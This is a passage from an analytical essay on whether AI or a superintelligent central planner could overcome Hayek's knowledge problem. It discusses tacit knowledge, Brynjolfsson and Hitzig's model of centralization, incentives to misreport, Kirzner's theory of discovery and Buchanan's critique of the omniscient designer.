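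Cockshott and Cottrell also think Hayek's tin example is a bad one. When the price of tin rises, a firm that uses it needs to know whether the rise will last. If miners are on strike, the firm should wait, and if the ore is running out, it should redesign its products, but today's price is the same in both cases. Hayek's defenders could point to futures markets, where the price of tin for delivery next year would reflect what traders expect, but most goods have no such market. Cockshott and Cottrell seem right that people who use prices well usually know much more than the price.

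The argument from statistics has aged worst, because a superintelligent planner could keep a record for every steel bar.

Economists have tried to settle the matter by counting how many numbers a system must communicate. In the Truth on the Market article, Brian Albrecht explains this measure, which Hayek's student Leonid Hurwicz developed. In one example, three buyers value a good at 3, 2 and 1 dollars, and three sellers have costs of 0, 1 and 2 dollars. Someone who knows all this announces a price of 1.50 and says who should trade. If all six accept, outsiders can be sure the allocation is efficient without learning anybody's valuation. The announcement contains six numbers: the price and five of the six people's trades, since the sixth follows from the others. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that no system can reach efficient outcomes with fewer numbers than a competitive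 market uses, and James Jordan later proved that no other system can match it. Albrecht concludes that AI cannot change this comparison.

Cockshott and Cottrell object that the measure ignores the work of delivering the messages, and make their own count. In their model of a market, a firm asks each supplier for a price, receives a quote, places an order and gets a delivery note. With 1,000 firms and 20 suppliers each, this takes 80,000 messages a round. In their planned economy, firms describe their techniques to the planner once. After that, each round requires only orders, delivery notes and stock reports, about 41,000 messages in total.

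This saving depends on the model's assumptions that techniques don't change and that each firm has only one. The workshop with two designs for its gates would have to report both, along with every variation its welders think of. With prices, it can choose between them without telling anyone, which is the economy of knowledge Hayek admired. But a superintelligent planner could easily handle a few million extra messages, so it matters little which system needs fewer. The message counts don't show whether the workshop can write the message at all, or whether the message is true.

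### Three obstacles for the planner

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines used Hayek's argument against its own industry's ambitions. It described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and said that any central intelligence would struggle to gather it. DBx (2026) quotes the passage with approval on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

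The company's four adjectives cover three obstacles. For example, the foreman of the gate workshop knows that the crane is free on Thursday, which a distant planner hasn't heard. He can tell from the sound of a weld whether it will hold, but he can't explain how. He also knows that the workshop could finish the order in 80 hours, though he has told his superiors 100.

Distance is the easiest obstacle for an AI to overcome. A sensor on a crane can report every minute, and a signal reaches the other side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. Where that delay is too long, the planner can leave the decision to a machine on site.

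The foreman's ear for a weld is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, stay upright by making small steering corrections that few of them could describe. Cockshott and Cottrell face the same difficulty with their spreadsheets, which they admit can show that a factory gets unusually good results from its inputs but not how.

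### Learning a skill from examples

Polanyi also said that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay that defends markets, concedes that self-driving cars now perform very well. Polanyi was still right about theory, because engineers did not write out a complete set of rules for driving. They trained models on recordings of roads and traffic, and the models learned patterns that no driver could have listed. The cars are therefore a counterexample to a common inference from Polanyi, that a skill nobody can put into words must stay with the person who has it.

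The essay argues that driving is a special case because it consists mostly of seeing things and moving in response. It contrasts driving with the work of a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is reacting to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she experiences these as one impression. She also chooses what to ask next, knows the town, and will hurt her reputation if she decides wrongly. A model trained on such meetings would have only what somebody decided to record, perhaps the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake. The essay concludes that more processing power would not narrow this gap.

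That conclusion is too strong. People could have said the same about driving, and the essay allows that large systems may absorb tacit knowledge without anyone telling them what to look for. Cameras and microphones would capture the pauses and the handshake. An AI that held the meetings could also choose its questions and learn which ones work. The bank manager's sensitivity matters to the bank only if it helps her predict which loans will go bad, and the bank can compare her predictions with a machine's.

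Lending is still much harder to learn than driving. A car's mistakes show up within seconds, and a fleet produces millions of examples a day. A loan may take years to fail, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Borrowers also adapt to how they are judged, which roads don't do. Business owners who know that software is checking their speech for hesitation will rehearse. So the example shows more about knowledge of people who have reasons to mislead than about knowledge that can't be put into words.

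### What happens when local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how AI affects organisations once it can pick up local knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain's head office and the managers of two of its cafés. Each café has physical assets, such as ovens, and each manager knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat. The ovens are worthless to anyone without that knowledge.

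In the model, how much effort each party makes depends on who owns the ovens. Contracts cannot specify everything, so each party decides how much effort to put into things like learning local tastes. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and each gets its Shapley value, which is what a party adds on average over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her ovens could carry on alone if the bargaining failed, so she gets a bigger share of what her effort produces and works harder.

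Headquarters, for its part, can coordinate the cafés if it owns both sets of ovens. Let v be the return on a manager's extra effort when she works with headquarters and has only her own ovens. Let λ be the factor by which joint control of both cafés multiplies this return, and α the fraction of it that she could achieve alone. Working with headquarters but without the other manager has a weight of 1/6 in her Shapley value, and working alone has a weight of 1/2. The case where all three work together counts equally under both arrangements, so it drops out of the comparison. That leaves

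central ownership: λv/6

local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

and her incentive is stronger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it owns the assets, so this condition is enough to make centralization better overall. If a manager could achieve 20 per cent of the return alone, coordination would have to raise it by more than 60 per cent.

Now suppose, as Hayek did, that managers cannot pass on their knowledge. When headquarters works with one manager, the other café's ovens are useless because the manager who knows how to use them is absent. Owning the ovens therefore gives headquarters no coordination gain, and it takes away the managers' option of carrying on alone. The better arrangement is for the managers to own the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion in terms of property rights. AI reverses this result if it makes the knowledge transferable.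 Headquarters can then hold both the ovens and the knowledge, and centralization is again better whenever λ > 1 + 3α.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes knowledge transferable. It digitizes existing records, it extracts know-how from recordings of skilled people at work, and it finds patterns that no human knew, as in fraud detection.

Headquarters may still be unable to handle everything it receives. With N cafés, of which it can process only K, the condition becomes

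λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, coordination would need to multiply returns sixfold if headquarters can process 20 of them, but raise returns by only about 20 per cent if it can process all 100. The model therefore predicts that AI will make firms larger and industries more concentrated, and leave local managers with less to decide.

Most of the early evidence comes from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to determine when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Studies also find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow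 larger. This evidence fits the model, but the trend started long before modern AI, and cheap imports or lax competition policy could produce the same figures.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss the objections that machines may continue to do poorly with dexterity, rare cases with little data, and unusual tastes. They reply that these objections assume humans will remain better at some tasks, whereas they ask what follows if AI can do all cognitive work.

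In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. In a restaurant franchise, much of the tacit knowledge, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while a manual already spells out what the local outlet does. An owner with a capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, and Goldfarb finds no reason in the chapter to expect more powerful systems to spread less widely.

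Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this reasoning can hold, but expect centralization to prevail where activities depend heavily on one another. Their model cannot show how common such cases are, because they assume the values of λ and α. If AI makes knowledge easy to copy, both the centre and the outlets can have it. That weakens Hayek's case against central control, but it isn't a reason to centralize.

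Goldfarb also questions whether this model supports conclusions about command economies. The two cases do differ greatly. A café chain buys flour and sells coffee at market prices, so its headquarters already knows what a loaf is worth. The same is true of Walmart. The model starts from a surplus in money, but a planner who had replaced all the markets would first have to work out how to measure a surplus.

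### Reasons to hide or distort

The café manager in the model has a good reason to keep her knowledge to herself, since she loses her bargaining position once headquarters has a copy of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig let the parties agree on ownership at the start, so headquarters could compensate her. A planner who installs cameras without such an agreement offers her nothing, and she may work differently when they are on.

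*Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how inside organisations, runs into this problem. Workers' AI agents query one another's records of past work, so that know-how can pass between colleagues who never meet. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Georg von Krogh had argued that people offer tacit knowledge only where they trust one another, and that no technical system can replace that trust. *Hivemind* argues that AI agents don't need trust, because an agent treats another's memory as a data source. But people still do the work that fills those memories. The design keeps each person's knowledge in a separate space and links it only to trusted others, which is nearly the opposite of handing it to a central planner.

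People would gain by falsifying many of their reports to a planner. Suppose the planner sets the gate workshop's target at whatever capacity the workshop reports, and pays a bonus for every gate above it. A workshop that can make 200 gates a month reports 160, makes 180 and collects the bonus for 20. It chooses not to make the other 20 so that the planner won't raise the target.

Albrecht gives the example of a government that asks people what a road is worth to them and charges them accordingly. They will say that they don't care about roads. He concludes that no amount of computing power fixes incentives.

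Better rules sometimes can, though. Suppose a road costs 90 and three residents would pay 30 each. It is worth 60 to Anna, 40 to Ben and 15 to Carl, so their net gains are 30, 10 and −15. Under a rule that the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, the government adds up the reported net gains and builds the road if the total is positive. It also charges anyone whose report changed the outcome an extra fee equal to the net loss to the others. Without Anna the total would be −5, so she pays an extra 5. Under this rule, nobody can gain by lying unless they coordinate with others. If Carl falsely reported −50, for example, he would block the road and avoid a loss of 15, but he would owe the 40 that Anna and Ben lost.

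The rule has weaknesses. Anna and Ben could agree to exaggerate together, and then neither would pay a fee. It also requires people to know what the road is worth to them and to believe that the government won't use their answers for anything else, such as setting next year's taxes.

A superintelligent planner could also compare the workshop's reported capacity with its electricity use, its steel deliveries and the output of similar workshops. This would make it difficult to lie about physical facts. It would still be easier to lie about how tired the welders are, or how much they would rather be at home, because the planner would have less to check those answers against.

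Markets also give people reasons to conceal what they know. Cockshott and Cottrell point out that a firm with a cheaper method keeps it secret from its rivals, who may learn of it only when they go bankrupt. A planned economy without trade secrets could send the better firm's engineers to teach the others. Those engineers might not have found the method without the prospect of profit, but once a method exists, a planner could spread it faster.

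How much people hide also depends on what they expect the planner to do with the truth. In the online thread that provoked Albrecht's article, Acemoglu (2023) found Hayek's argument unsatisfying because it leaves out control. He saw a bigger danger in a planner who could collect all the information and "could do lots of bad things with it". In a Project Syndicate column that year, he gave the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, rather than failing to compute the right allocation.

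Acemoglu presents this as a separate objection to planning, but it also bears on the knowledge problem. A farmer who expects the planner to seize his surplus will hide it, and Clarke's rule won't stop him, because it assumes the planner will follow it. A more capable planner can find more of the grain, but the farmer also has more reason to fear it. Acemoglu thinks markets are at risk too. A few technology companies already hold much of the world's information, so he wants regulation and democratic control to keep it dispersed.

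### Would planning destroy its own data?

In an August 2026 *Financial Times* column, excerpted in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), Martin Sandbu suggests that AI could make possible the planned economy that many people dreamt of in the twentieth century. He argues that AI can gather prices from vast numbers of transactions, and may eventually do without them by predicting who wants what, and who can produce it at what cost, better than prices could ever summarize.

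The economist Craig Pirrong replied within weeks in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, published on Streetwise Professor. He argues that if AI allocates resources, the transactions Sandbu wants it to learn from will never take place. He adds that firms need accounting systems and bonus schemes because they already struggle to find out what their own employees know, and he sees no reason why AI would find it easy. Econlib carries a more general version of his main argument, that economic information exists only as part of the process that generates it.

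The general version is false for some information, such as the weight of the steel in a yard, which is the same whether or not anyone is trading it. Pirrong's argument is better, but its strength depends on which markets the planner abolishes. Lange's scheme, for example, kept markets for consumer goods and labour.

| Information | If the planner abolishes all markets | If people still choose their purchases and jobs |
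|---|---|---|
| Stocks, output, state of machines | Sensors can supply it | Sensors can supply it |
| Techniques in use | Records and observation can supply it | Records and observation can supply it |
| What consumers would give up for a good | Mostly lost | Shop sales supply it for goods on offer |
| What pay people want for a job | Mostly lost | Job choices supply it |
| Value of existing steel, machines and land | Market prices lost, shadow prices possible if the planner knows what people value | Market prices lost, shadow prices possible |
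| Investors' bids on untried projects | Lost | Lost |

Kling, in *can computers solve the socialist calculation problem*, shows how rationing hides consumers' preferences. A family will gladly use extra coupons for either corn flakes or wheat bread, so its use of them doesn't reveal which it would rather have. The planner can learn this by giving the family money, or points that it can spend on either. Pirrong gives how a person weighs leisure against consumption, which may change from day to day, as an example of something no outsider can know. But if people can choose their hours at a known wage, a planner can observe that choice as well as any employer can.

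A planner could also use records of past markets, though these would become outdated. AI models that predict consumers' choices would help fill gaps, as long as the planner kept correcting them against real choices.

For steel, machines and land, shadow prices could mostly replace the lost market prices. Pirrong mentions the American electricity grid, where regional operators collect offers from power companies, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes, and feed them into a program that decides which plants run. The calculation is already centralized, and Pirrong compares the system to Lange's market socialism. But the costs come from companies that stand to lose money if their offers are wrong. If the planner owned the power stations, it could read their fuel use directly. It could even use forecasts of rain and demand to value the water behind a dam, which depends on how much gas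 that water will save next week.

Investors' bids are harder to replace. When ten companies bid for a building site, their bids reflect ten different guesses about what people will want there in twenty years. No sensor would pick up these guesses, because most of them become definite only when somebody has to decide how much money to risk. A superintelligent planner would make its own forecast, which might well be more accurate than all ten. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a Dutch pension manager's reply to Sandbu, accepts that AI might solve today's information problem, including how many shoes people need and who can make them most cheaply. It objects that some of the information a planner needs does not exist until somebody has tried an idea and seen whether it works.

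## The claim that competition creates the knowledge it uses

Hayek made the Dutch pension manager's point at length in a 1968 German lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He describes competition as a way of discovering facts that otherwise "would remain unknown or at least would not be used".

That description fits several different situations. A scrapyard near the gate workshop may be selling sound steel at half the usual price, and nobody at the workshop has noticed. A new welding line may prove cheaper than the old one, but nobody can be sure until it has run for some months. Customers who have only seen black gates may have no settled view of what a blue one would be worth to them.

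The discovery reading of the knowledge problem makes three claims. Some opportunities exist but go unnoticed, some results become known only by trial, and some wants form only when people choose. Writers in this tradition move freely between these claims, although a planner would need very different abilities to deal with the problem each one describes. It could find an overlooked scrapyard by looking carefully. To learn how a new welding line performs, it would have to build one or find some substitute for building one. But if customers have not yet formed a view about blue gates, the planner could not discover that view in advance by looking or building.

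### Searching for what one knows is missing

Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, considers how a planner might answer Hayek's 1945 essay. The planner could treat scattered knowledge as one more scarce resource. Collecting it takes time and effort, so a sensible planner stops when collecting more is no longer worth it, and accepts the remaining ignorance like any other shortage.

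Economists had a theory for this, which George Stigler began in 1961. Suppose dealers' prices for a tonne of steel are spread evenly between 400 and 500 euros, and the workshop has a quote of p euros. One more phone call will save it (p − 400)²/200 euros on average. If a call costs 2 euros of somebody's time, the workshop should keep calling until it gets a quote of 420 euros or less. To use this rule, the workshop must know what it is looking for and roughly how prices vary. The calculation leaves out the scrapyard because nobody at the workshop has thought of it as a source of steel.

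Kirzner illustrates the difference with a telephone number. A man's plan requires him to speak to a certain person. He thinks he doesn't have her number, so he sets out to find it. Even if the search succeeds, the plan may still go wrong. She may be the wrong person to speak to, she may be in the same room, or her number may be on the list beside his telephone. He cannot plan a search for these facts, because he does not know that he is missing them. A firm false belief has the same effect. Planning the search more carefully would not help, since he can overlook things at that stage too.

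Teraji (2021), in *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, distinguishes a lack of information, where people know the extent of their ignorance, from a lack of awareness, where they don't. Kirzner thinks central planners suffer especially badly from a lack of awareness, because the facts they overlook are scattered among millions of people. Even if planners realise they are missing something, they won't know where to look.

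### Alertness and profit

Kirzner calls the ability to notice such things alertness. His standard example in *How Markets Work* (1997) is a good that sells at two prices in two parts of the same market, with no transport cost between them. In Econlib's version, the prices are 10 and 15 dollars. The buyers paying 15 dollars and the sellers accepting 10 don't know that they could get a better price, so they have no reason to change what they do, and the gap could last forever.

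Then somebody notices the gap, buys at 10 and sells at 15. This pushes the low price up and the high price down until the gap has more or less closed. Kirzner contrasts this with a case where buyers know about the cheaper price but think finding the seller is too much trouble. That gap could persist too, because the search may still not be worth the trouble tomorrow. He concludes that the theory of search cannot explain why prices tend to come together, and that economists need alertness to explain it.

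In Kirzner's account, alertness is not a resource like labour, so nobody decides how much of it to use. But *Discovery and the Deepself* quotes his view that people "tend to notice that which it is in their interest to notice". Profit therefore matters, because a price gap rewards whoever spots it, while a planning official who overlooks it loses nothing.

Kling, reviewing Kirzner's collected papers for Econlib, asks who would notice new opportunities under Lange's scheme. A computer that adjusts prices to shortages could give a car manager the information he needs to divide production between compact and mid-size models. But neither the computer's task nor the manager's includes coming up with a ride-sharing service. Kling argues that a socialist economy would need "designated innovators", and he doubts that they would take the right risks if they were playing for tokens instead of money.

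The theory is weakest in explaining how profit draws attention. Kirzner admits that "we know very little" about this and argues from the plain fact that the attraction is powerful. That is plausible for people who want money and have limited attention, but it doesn't show that a differently built observer would need the prospect of profit to notice anything.

Leonid Hurwicz, whose work on message counts grew partly out of Hayek's 1945 essay, raised other doubts in a comment that followed Kirzner's 1984 paper. He thought the problem was simply that people must decide without complete and accurate information. Everyone faces this problem, not just planners, and there are well-developed theories of how to handle it. He also questioned whether markets reliably correct their mistakes. He, Kenneth Arrow and H. D. Block had identified conditions under which competitive prices settle down, but Herbert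 Scarf showed in 1960 that in other cases they never do. Hurwicz judged Kirzner's case for markets "not proven".

His first objection misses part of Kirzner's argument. Anyone who uses decision theory has to start with a list of possibilities, and the scrapyard isn't on the workshop's list. Yet people do deliberately try to reduce this kind of ignorance. A firm sends buyers to trade fairs without knowing what they will find, and a planner could send out scouts for the same reason. Kirzner is right that nobody can search for a specific thing without having thought of it, but exploration can still be deliberate. Kirzner's comparison of markets with planning therefore depends on the factual question of which would explore better.

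### Do the opportunities already exist?

If the opportunities exist before anybody notices them, a better observer could find them. Kirzner gives two answers, a page apart, about whether they exist beforehand. He first writes that a discoverer notices something that was "already costlessly knowable" and that people had inexcusably overlooked. He then writes that a person who seizes an opportunity is not taking something given, but is "at that moment, declaring that opportunity to exist".

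The first description fits the goods at 10 and 15 dollars. Both prices are facts, and a machine that could read every price list would spot the gap instantly. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2022), Kirzner grants, as Hayek did in 1945, that the economic problem would be "merely" a matter of computation if people already had all the relevant information. A planner that noticed everything noticeable today would not quite have all that information, but it would have answered the claim about unnoticed opportunities.

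The second description fits an entrepreneur who buys land for a hotel because she expects tourists in ten years. Whether she has found an opportunity depends on what tourists, airlines and rival hotels later do. If the tourists don't come, there was no opportunity, however alert she felt. No observer could have known the outcome from the state of the world on the day she bought the land, although some would have forecast it better than others. Her case involves results that somebody can learn only by trying, or wants that people have not yet formed, rather than something overlooked in plain sight.

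Kirzner joins the two descriptions by following Mises, who held that everyone who acts in an uncertain world is to some extent an entrepreneur. Every act then counts as a discovery, because the person acting also decides what to aim for and what means to rely on. This definition is too broad to distinguish markets from planning. A planner that decides to build a railway also faces an unknown future, so its decision would count as a discovery too.

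### Two firms and a fact about cost

Hayek begins his 1968 lecture by pointing out that it would be absurd to hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if everyone knew the winner in advance. He argues that economic competition is likewise useful only to the extent that its results are unpredictable and differ from anything anyone could have aimed for. It must therefore disappoint some participants.

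Hayek thought economists' own assumptions had kept them from seeing that competition creates the knowledge it uses. Their theory began with given quantities of scarce goods, although competition has to discover which things are goods and how scarce they are. Their model of "perfect competition" assumed that everybody already knew the relevant facts, so it described the situation after competition had discovered them.

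Lavoie explains how this happens through rivalry, his word for the clash of incompatible plans in a market, which shows which plans were mistaken. Under Lange's rules, managers treat prices as fixed, whereas in a market the entrepreneur is the "causal force that moves prices", as Lavoie puts it in a passage that Kirzner quotes. Entrepreneurs bid against one another, which Mises compares to an auction, and use the latest prices only as a starting point for guessing future ones.

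Suppose two firms plan to mass-produce gates for the same city, which will buy enough gates to support only one factory. One firm will weld steel with robots and expects each gate to cost 60 euros. The other will cast aluminium in reusable moulds and expects a cost of 55. The steel firm has heard this figure and doesn't believe it. The plans are incompatible because both firms count on the same orders.

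Both need technicians from a small local pool, and their bids raise the technicians' pay from 25 to 30 euros an hour. Each gate takes 0.4 hours of a technician's time, so the cost per gate rises by 2 euros, to 62 and 57 euros. A lift-repair company that employs the same kind of technician postpones some of its work.

Then the factories open. The casting firm pays 8,000 euros for each mould and had expected it to make 1,000 gates, at a mould cost of 8 euros a gate. At full speed the moulds crack after 400 gates, which raises the mould cost to 20 euros a gate and the total cost to 69. The steel firm charges 66, so the casting firm loses 3 euros on every gate, runs out of money and closes. The technicians' pay drops again, and the lift company catches up on its repairs.

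People can now learn from the bankruptcy that casting gates this way costs about 69 euros. Nobody knew this before. The casting firm's engineers believed the lower figure, and the steel firm had only a suspicion. A planner could not have pieced the fact together from what several people knew.

The case also shows why Lavoie separated discovery from the two better-known difficulties of planning, the size of the calculation and the motives of managers. All three appear in the title of his 1990 paper, "Computation, Incentives, and Discovery". The casting firm's arithmetic was correct and its managers had their own money at stake, but they were wrong because nobody had yet run the moulds at full speed.

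### Competition or experiment?

The casting firm learned about its moulds by using them, and it would have learned the same thing if the steel firm had never existed. Barone's ministry would also have learned it from its trial plants. So the claim that some results become known only by trial is, strictly, a claim about experiment rather than competition. A planner can fully accept it and run experiments.

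Competition also provides a way to decide who may experiment and when to stop. The casting firm had to persuade its investors but not the steel firm, the city or a planning board. It closed when its money ran out, regardless of what its managers still believed about moulds. A planner has to make both decisions itself, or copy competition by giving separate teams their own budgets and letting the losing teams fail. Hayek especially stressed permission to experiment. He argued that people change their habits when a few who are willing to experiment succeed and the rest have to imitate them, which cannot happen if the majority can stop the few from trying.

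These are serious advantages, but they don't follow from the fact that the results are unknown beforehand. Somebody has to show that markets choose and end experiments better than the alternative, and markets have faults here too. Acting on a mistake, the casting firm bid up technicians' pay, and people waited longer for lift repairs as a result. An outsider could tell from its bankruptcy that the venture had failed, but might blame bad management instead of the moulds. And the steel firm, now alone, can raise its price to just below what casting would cost. Hurwicz made a similar point against Kirzner. Where costs fall as output grows, only a few firms may survive, and no theorem establishes that the result is efficient.

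Hayek said that science looks for general facts that stay true, while competition discovers particular circumstances that soon change. The cracking of the moulds is closer to a scientific fact, since the same mould would crack in the same way anywhere. The technicians' value that spring is closer to what Hayek thought competition discovers, because it depended on everybody else's plans at the time. A planner could ask both teams for their plans and compute a shadow price for the technicians, but that price, like the market wage, would be only as good as the teams' beliefs about their own methods.

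Hayek also said in the lecture that he would not discuss how competition contributes to technical progress. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, regards this omission as a serious flaw. Firms compete through new products and methods as well as through prices and costs, and nobody can foresee all the consequences of an innovation, some of which may be harmful. If the casting firm had succeeded with a coating that later poisoned the soil under the gates, competition would have discovered a cheap gate and created a problem that no one was looking for. Witt concludes that discovery through competition is an ambiguous benefit, which weakens Hayek's case for leaving competition alone. The objection also applies to any planner that introduces untried products, though a planner might find it easier to halt a harmful one.

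### What nobody can check

Hayek concluded from his own argument that the theory cannot be verified in just those cases where it is interesting. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an observer would need a list of all the facts it could have discovered, and anyone who had such a list would not need competition. An experimenter could build an artificial economy in which he knows all the facts beforehand, much like the 2026 simulation that compared a planner with two markets, but Hayek thought the outcome of such a test would be of little interest.

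He thought people could still check whether societies that use competition discover more than societies that don't, and that the history of civilisation strongly confirms that they do. He pointed out that science is in the same position. Nobody can prove scientifically that scientific procedures are the best ones, and people rely on them because they have given better results than the alternatives.

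Hayek insisted on comparing markets with other available methods, instead of with an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. He granted that an economy would produce more than a market does if someone could enter into a computer all the knowledge that anyone possessed or could acquire. He set this aside because no known procedure would achieve it. This is a sensible way to judge a method, but the conclusion covers only the alternatives that people have tried. A superintelligent planner would be a new procedure, so the record of twentieth-century ministries would be weak evidence about it.

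The same difficulty makes planning hard to check. Every factory in a planned economy could meet its target while everyone overlooked a much cheaper way of making gates, and nobody could tell this from the production figures. In a market, an outsider who suspects that a cheaper method exists can set up a firm and find out. A planner that forbids rivals removes the comparison Hayek relied on, so even an honest planner could not show that it was doing well.

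### Buchanan's omniscient designer

The economist James Buchanan went further than Hayek, who had allowed that a fully informed mind could do better than the market. Buchanan's short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, responds to an essay in which Norman Barry said that spontaneous order looks like the product of an omniscient designer. Many economists make similar comparisons to convey how well markets work. Buchanan complains that they may have "given the game away" by implying that such a designer could do the market's job.

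The usual reasoning relies on utility functions, which rank everything a person might have from most to least preferred. If a designer knew everybody's utility function and all the limits on resources, it could work out what the market would produce and order the same result. Markets would then be better only because they need less information.

Buchanan denies that people have such functions before they choose. They face real choices, and the choosing creates the function that an economist can later fit to what they did. People don't know what they will choose until they enter the market. He concludes that it is therefore logically impossible for even an omniscient designer to know what they will choose, unless we deny that people have free will.

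The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone. A woman may not know what she will order in a restaurant, while her husband does. To show that even an omniscient designer couldn't know, Buchanan has to hold that there is no fact about what she will order until she orders. He assumes this as part of what free will means. As Russo explains, Buchanan thinks that if a mind foreknew a choice, the choice would not be free. Philosophers and theologians have argued about this for centuries, and many think that knowing what somebody will do doesn't force her to do it.

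Even if Buchanan is right about free will, his argument shows only that a designer could not be certain of duplicating the market's result in every detail. A planner would need only forecasts that are usually right, and entrepreneurs have to manage with the same. A firm that builds a factory for blue gates is also betting on choices its customers have not yet made. How well such choices can be predicted is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between products such as bread and wedding dresses.

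In the note, Buchanan also defines the order of a market as the outcome of the process that generates it, so there can be no order without voluntary trading. By this definition, a planner who delivered to every household exactly the goods it would have bought would still have failed to produce order. This conclusion follows from how Buchanan uses the word, so it is not evidence about what planners can know.

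Buchanan seems to have seen this, because he says his point comes down to the difference between judging a society by its end state and by how that state came about. He wanted economists to stop treating markets as a means to an efficient result. Someone may well think it matters that people chose their own goods, even if a planner would have sent them the same ones. But this is a moral reason to prefer markets, and it would still hold if people were entirely predictable.

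### A market without a goal

Buchanan developed the idea with Viktor Vanberg in *The Market as a Creative Process* (1991), which draws on the chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on systems that form patterns while far from equilibrium. They wanted economists to stop modelling markets on conventional physics, where the starting conditions fix the result, and to treat markets as open-ended and creative. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), they write that the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". It lets people pursue what they value and gives them reasons to try new ways of doing things, but it has no goal that anyone could define independently. Their follow-up paper, *Constitutional Implications of Radical Subjectivism* (2002), examines how creative choice, an idea they take from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, generates economic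 value.

If they are right, a planner who maximises something is doing a different task from a market, not the same task faster. *Economics for a creative world* states a related difficulty mathematically. Standard models begin with a fixed, complete list of the states the economy could be in, and such a list is incompatible with genuine novelty. The planner who used linear programming to choose between heavy and light gates had two methods to compare. If somebody invents a third, the planner has a different problem, and even an exact solution to the old one could not have included the new method.

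However, a planner can add the third method once it exists and solve the problem again. So the argument is much weaker against a plan that somebody keeps revising than against one that fixes everything in advance. It also creates a problem for people who defend markets. If there is no independent standard for judging what a market produces, nobody can say that it produces more of what people want than a planner would. Buchanan may have accepted this, since he thought economists should give up such comparisons, but most defenders of markets make them regularly.

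Hayek took a middle position. He agreed that a market serves no single ranking of goals, and he preferred to call it a "catallaxy" because an "economy" in the strict sense does serve one. But he thought markets could do well or badly, and he proposed to judge them by how much they improve the chances of any person picked at random, whatever that person's goals. This standard also applies to planners, so anyone who adopts it cannot rule a planner out by definition and has to compare results.

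### The restatement against AI planning

Boettke and Candela (2023) apply these arguments to artificial intelligence in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*. "Technosocialism" is Brett King and Richard Petty's word for socialism that relies on advanced computing. One of its clearest advocates is Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Ma expects the planned economy to grow over the next three decades, because with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market" (quoted in Boettke and Candela 2023, via the blog Conversable Economist).

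Boettke and Candela reply that this repeats Lange's market socialism. In their view, the relevant knowledge depends on its context and emerges only through the exchange of property rights. They conclude that better computers cannot replace competitive discovery, and that the arguments of Mises, Hayek, Kirzner and Lavoie are as relevant as ever.

| Step in the argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| If planners knew everything and nothing changed, there would be no calculation problem | No discovery claim; Mises conceded a version of this in 1920 |
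| Real people face uncertainty and are ignorant of much of their surroundings | Unnoticed opportunities |
| To assume change away is also to assume away innovation and growth | Results known only by trial |
| The relevant knowledge emerges only through the exchange of property rights | Wants formed in choosing, or proof that no other way of experimenting will do |
| Advances in computing therefore cannot replace the market | The previous step, and also that a planner could not notice or experiment as well as a market does |

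The early steps are sound, and they are a good objection to the view that a planner needs only a large enough set of equations. Ma may hold that view, though his statement is too vague to be sure. But a planner also faces uncertainty and can also innovate, so these steps alone aren't a reason to prefer markets.

The argument depends almost entirely on the word "only" in its fourth step. The moulds would have cracked no matter who owned them. The price of steel at the scrapyard did depend on ownership and exchange, but only because somebody had put the steel up for sale, and anyone could inspect the steel's quality. Knowledge of what people will give up for one thing rather than another does seem to require exchange. But customers who spend their wages in state-owned shops are also exchanging property, and they reveal a good deal about what they will give up. To extend the argument to private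 ownership of factories, Boettke and Candela also need to show that nobody will test a production method properly without owning what it puts at risk, which is a claim about incentives and about who makes a good experimenter.

Conversable Economist conflates the claims in the same way when it explains the argument. It says that firms do not know their costs until they produce, consumers do not know their choices until they choose, and nobody knows which innovations will succeed until people try them. It concludes that it is "literally impossible" for a planner to foresee all of this. That conclusion is too strong for production, because a planner that runs trials does not need to foresee its costs. It is more plausible for consumers, if Buchanan is right that their preferences form as they choose.

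Dapprich and Greenwood reply to Boettke and Candela. They describe a stalemate in which Austrian economists answer each new proposal for planning by saying that it doesn't address the real problem. They object to concluding from a philosophical account of what markets are that huge advances in computing make no difference. The objection is fair, because even if a market is a process of discovery, a planner with better instruments could still notice more and run better trials than earlier planners did. How much that would help depends on what there is to discover.

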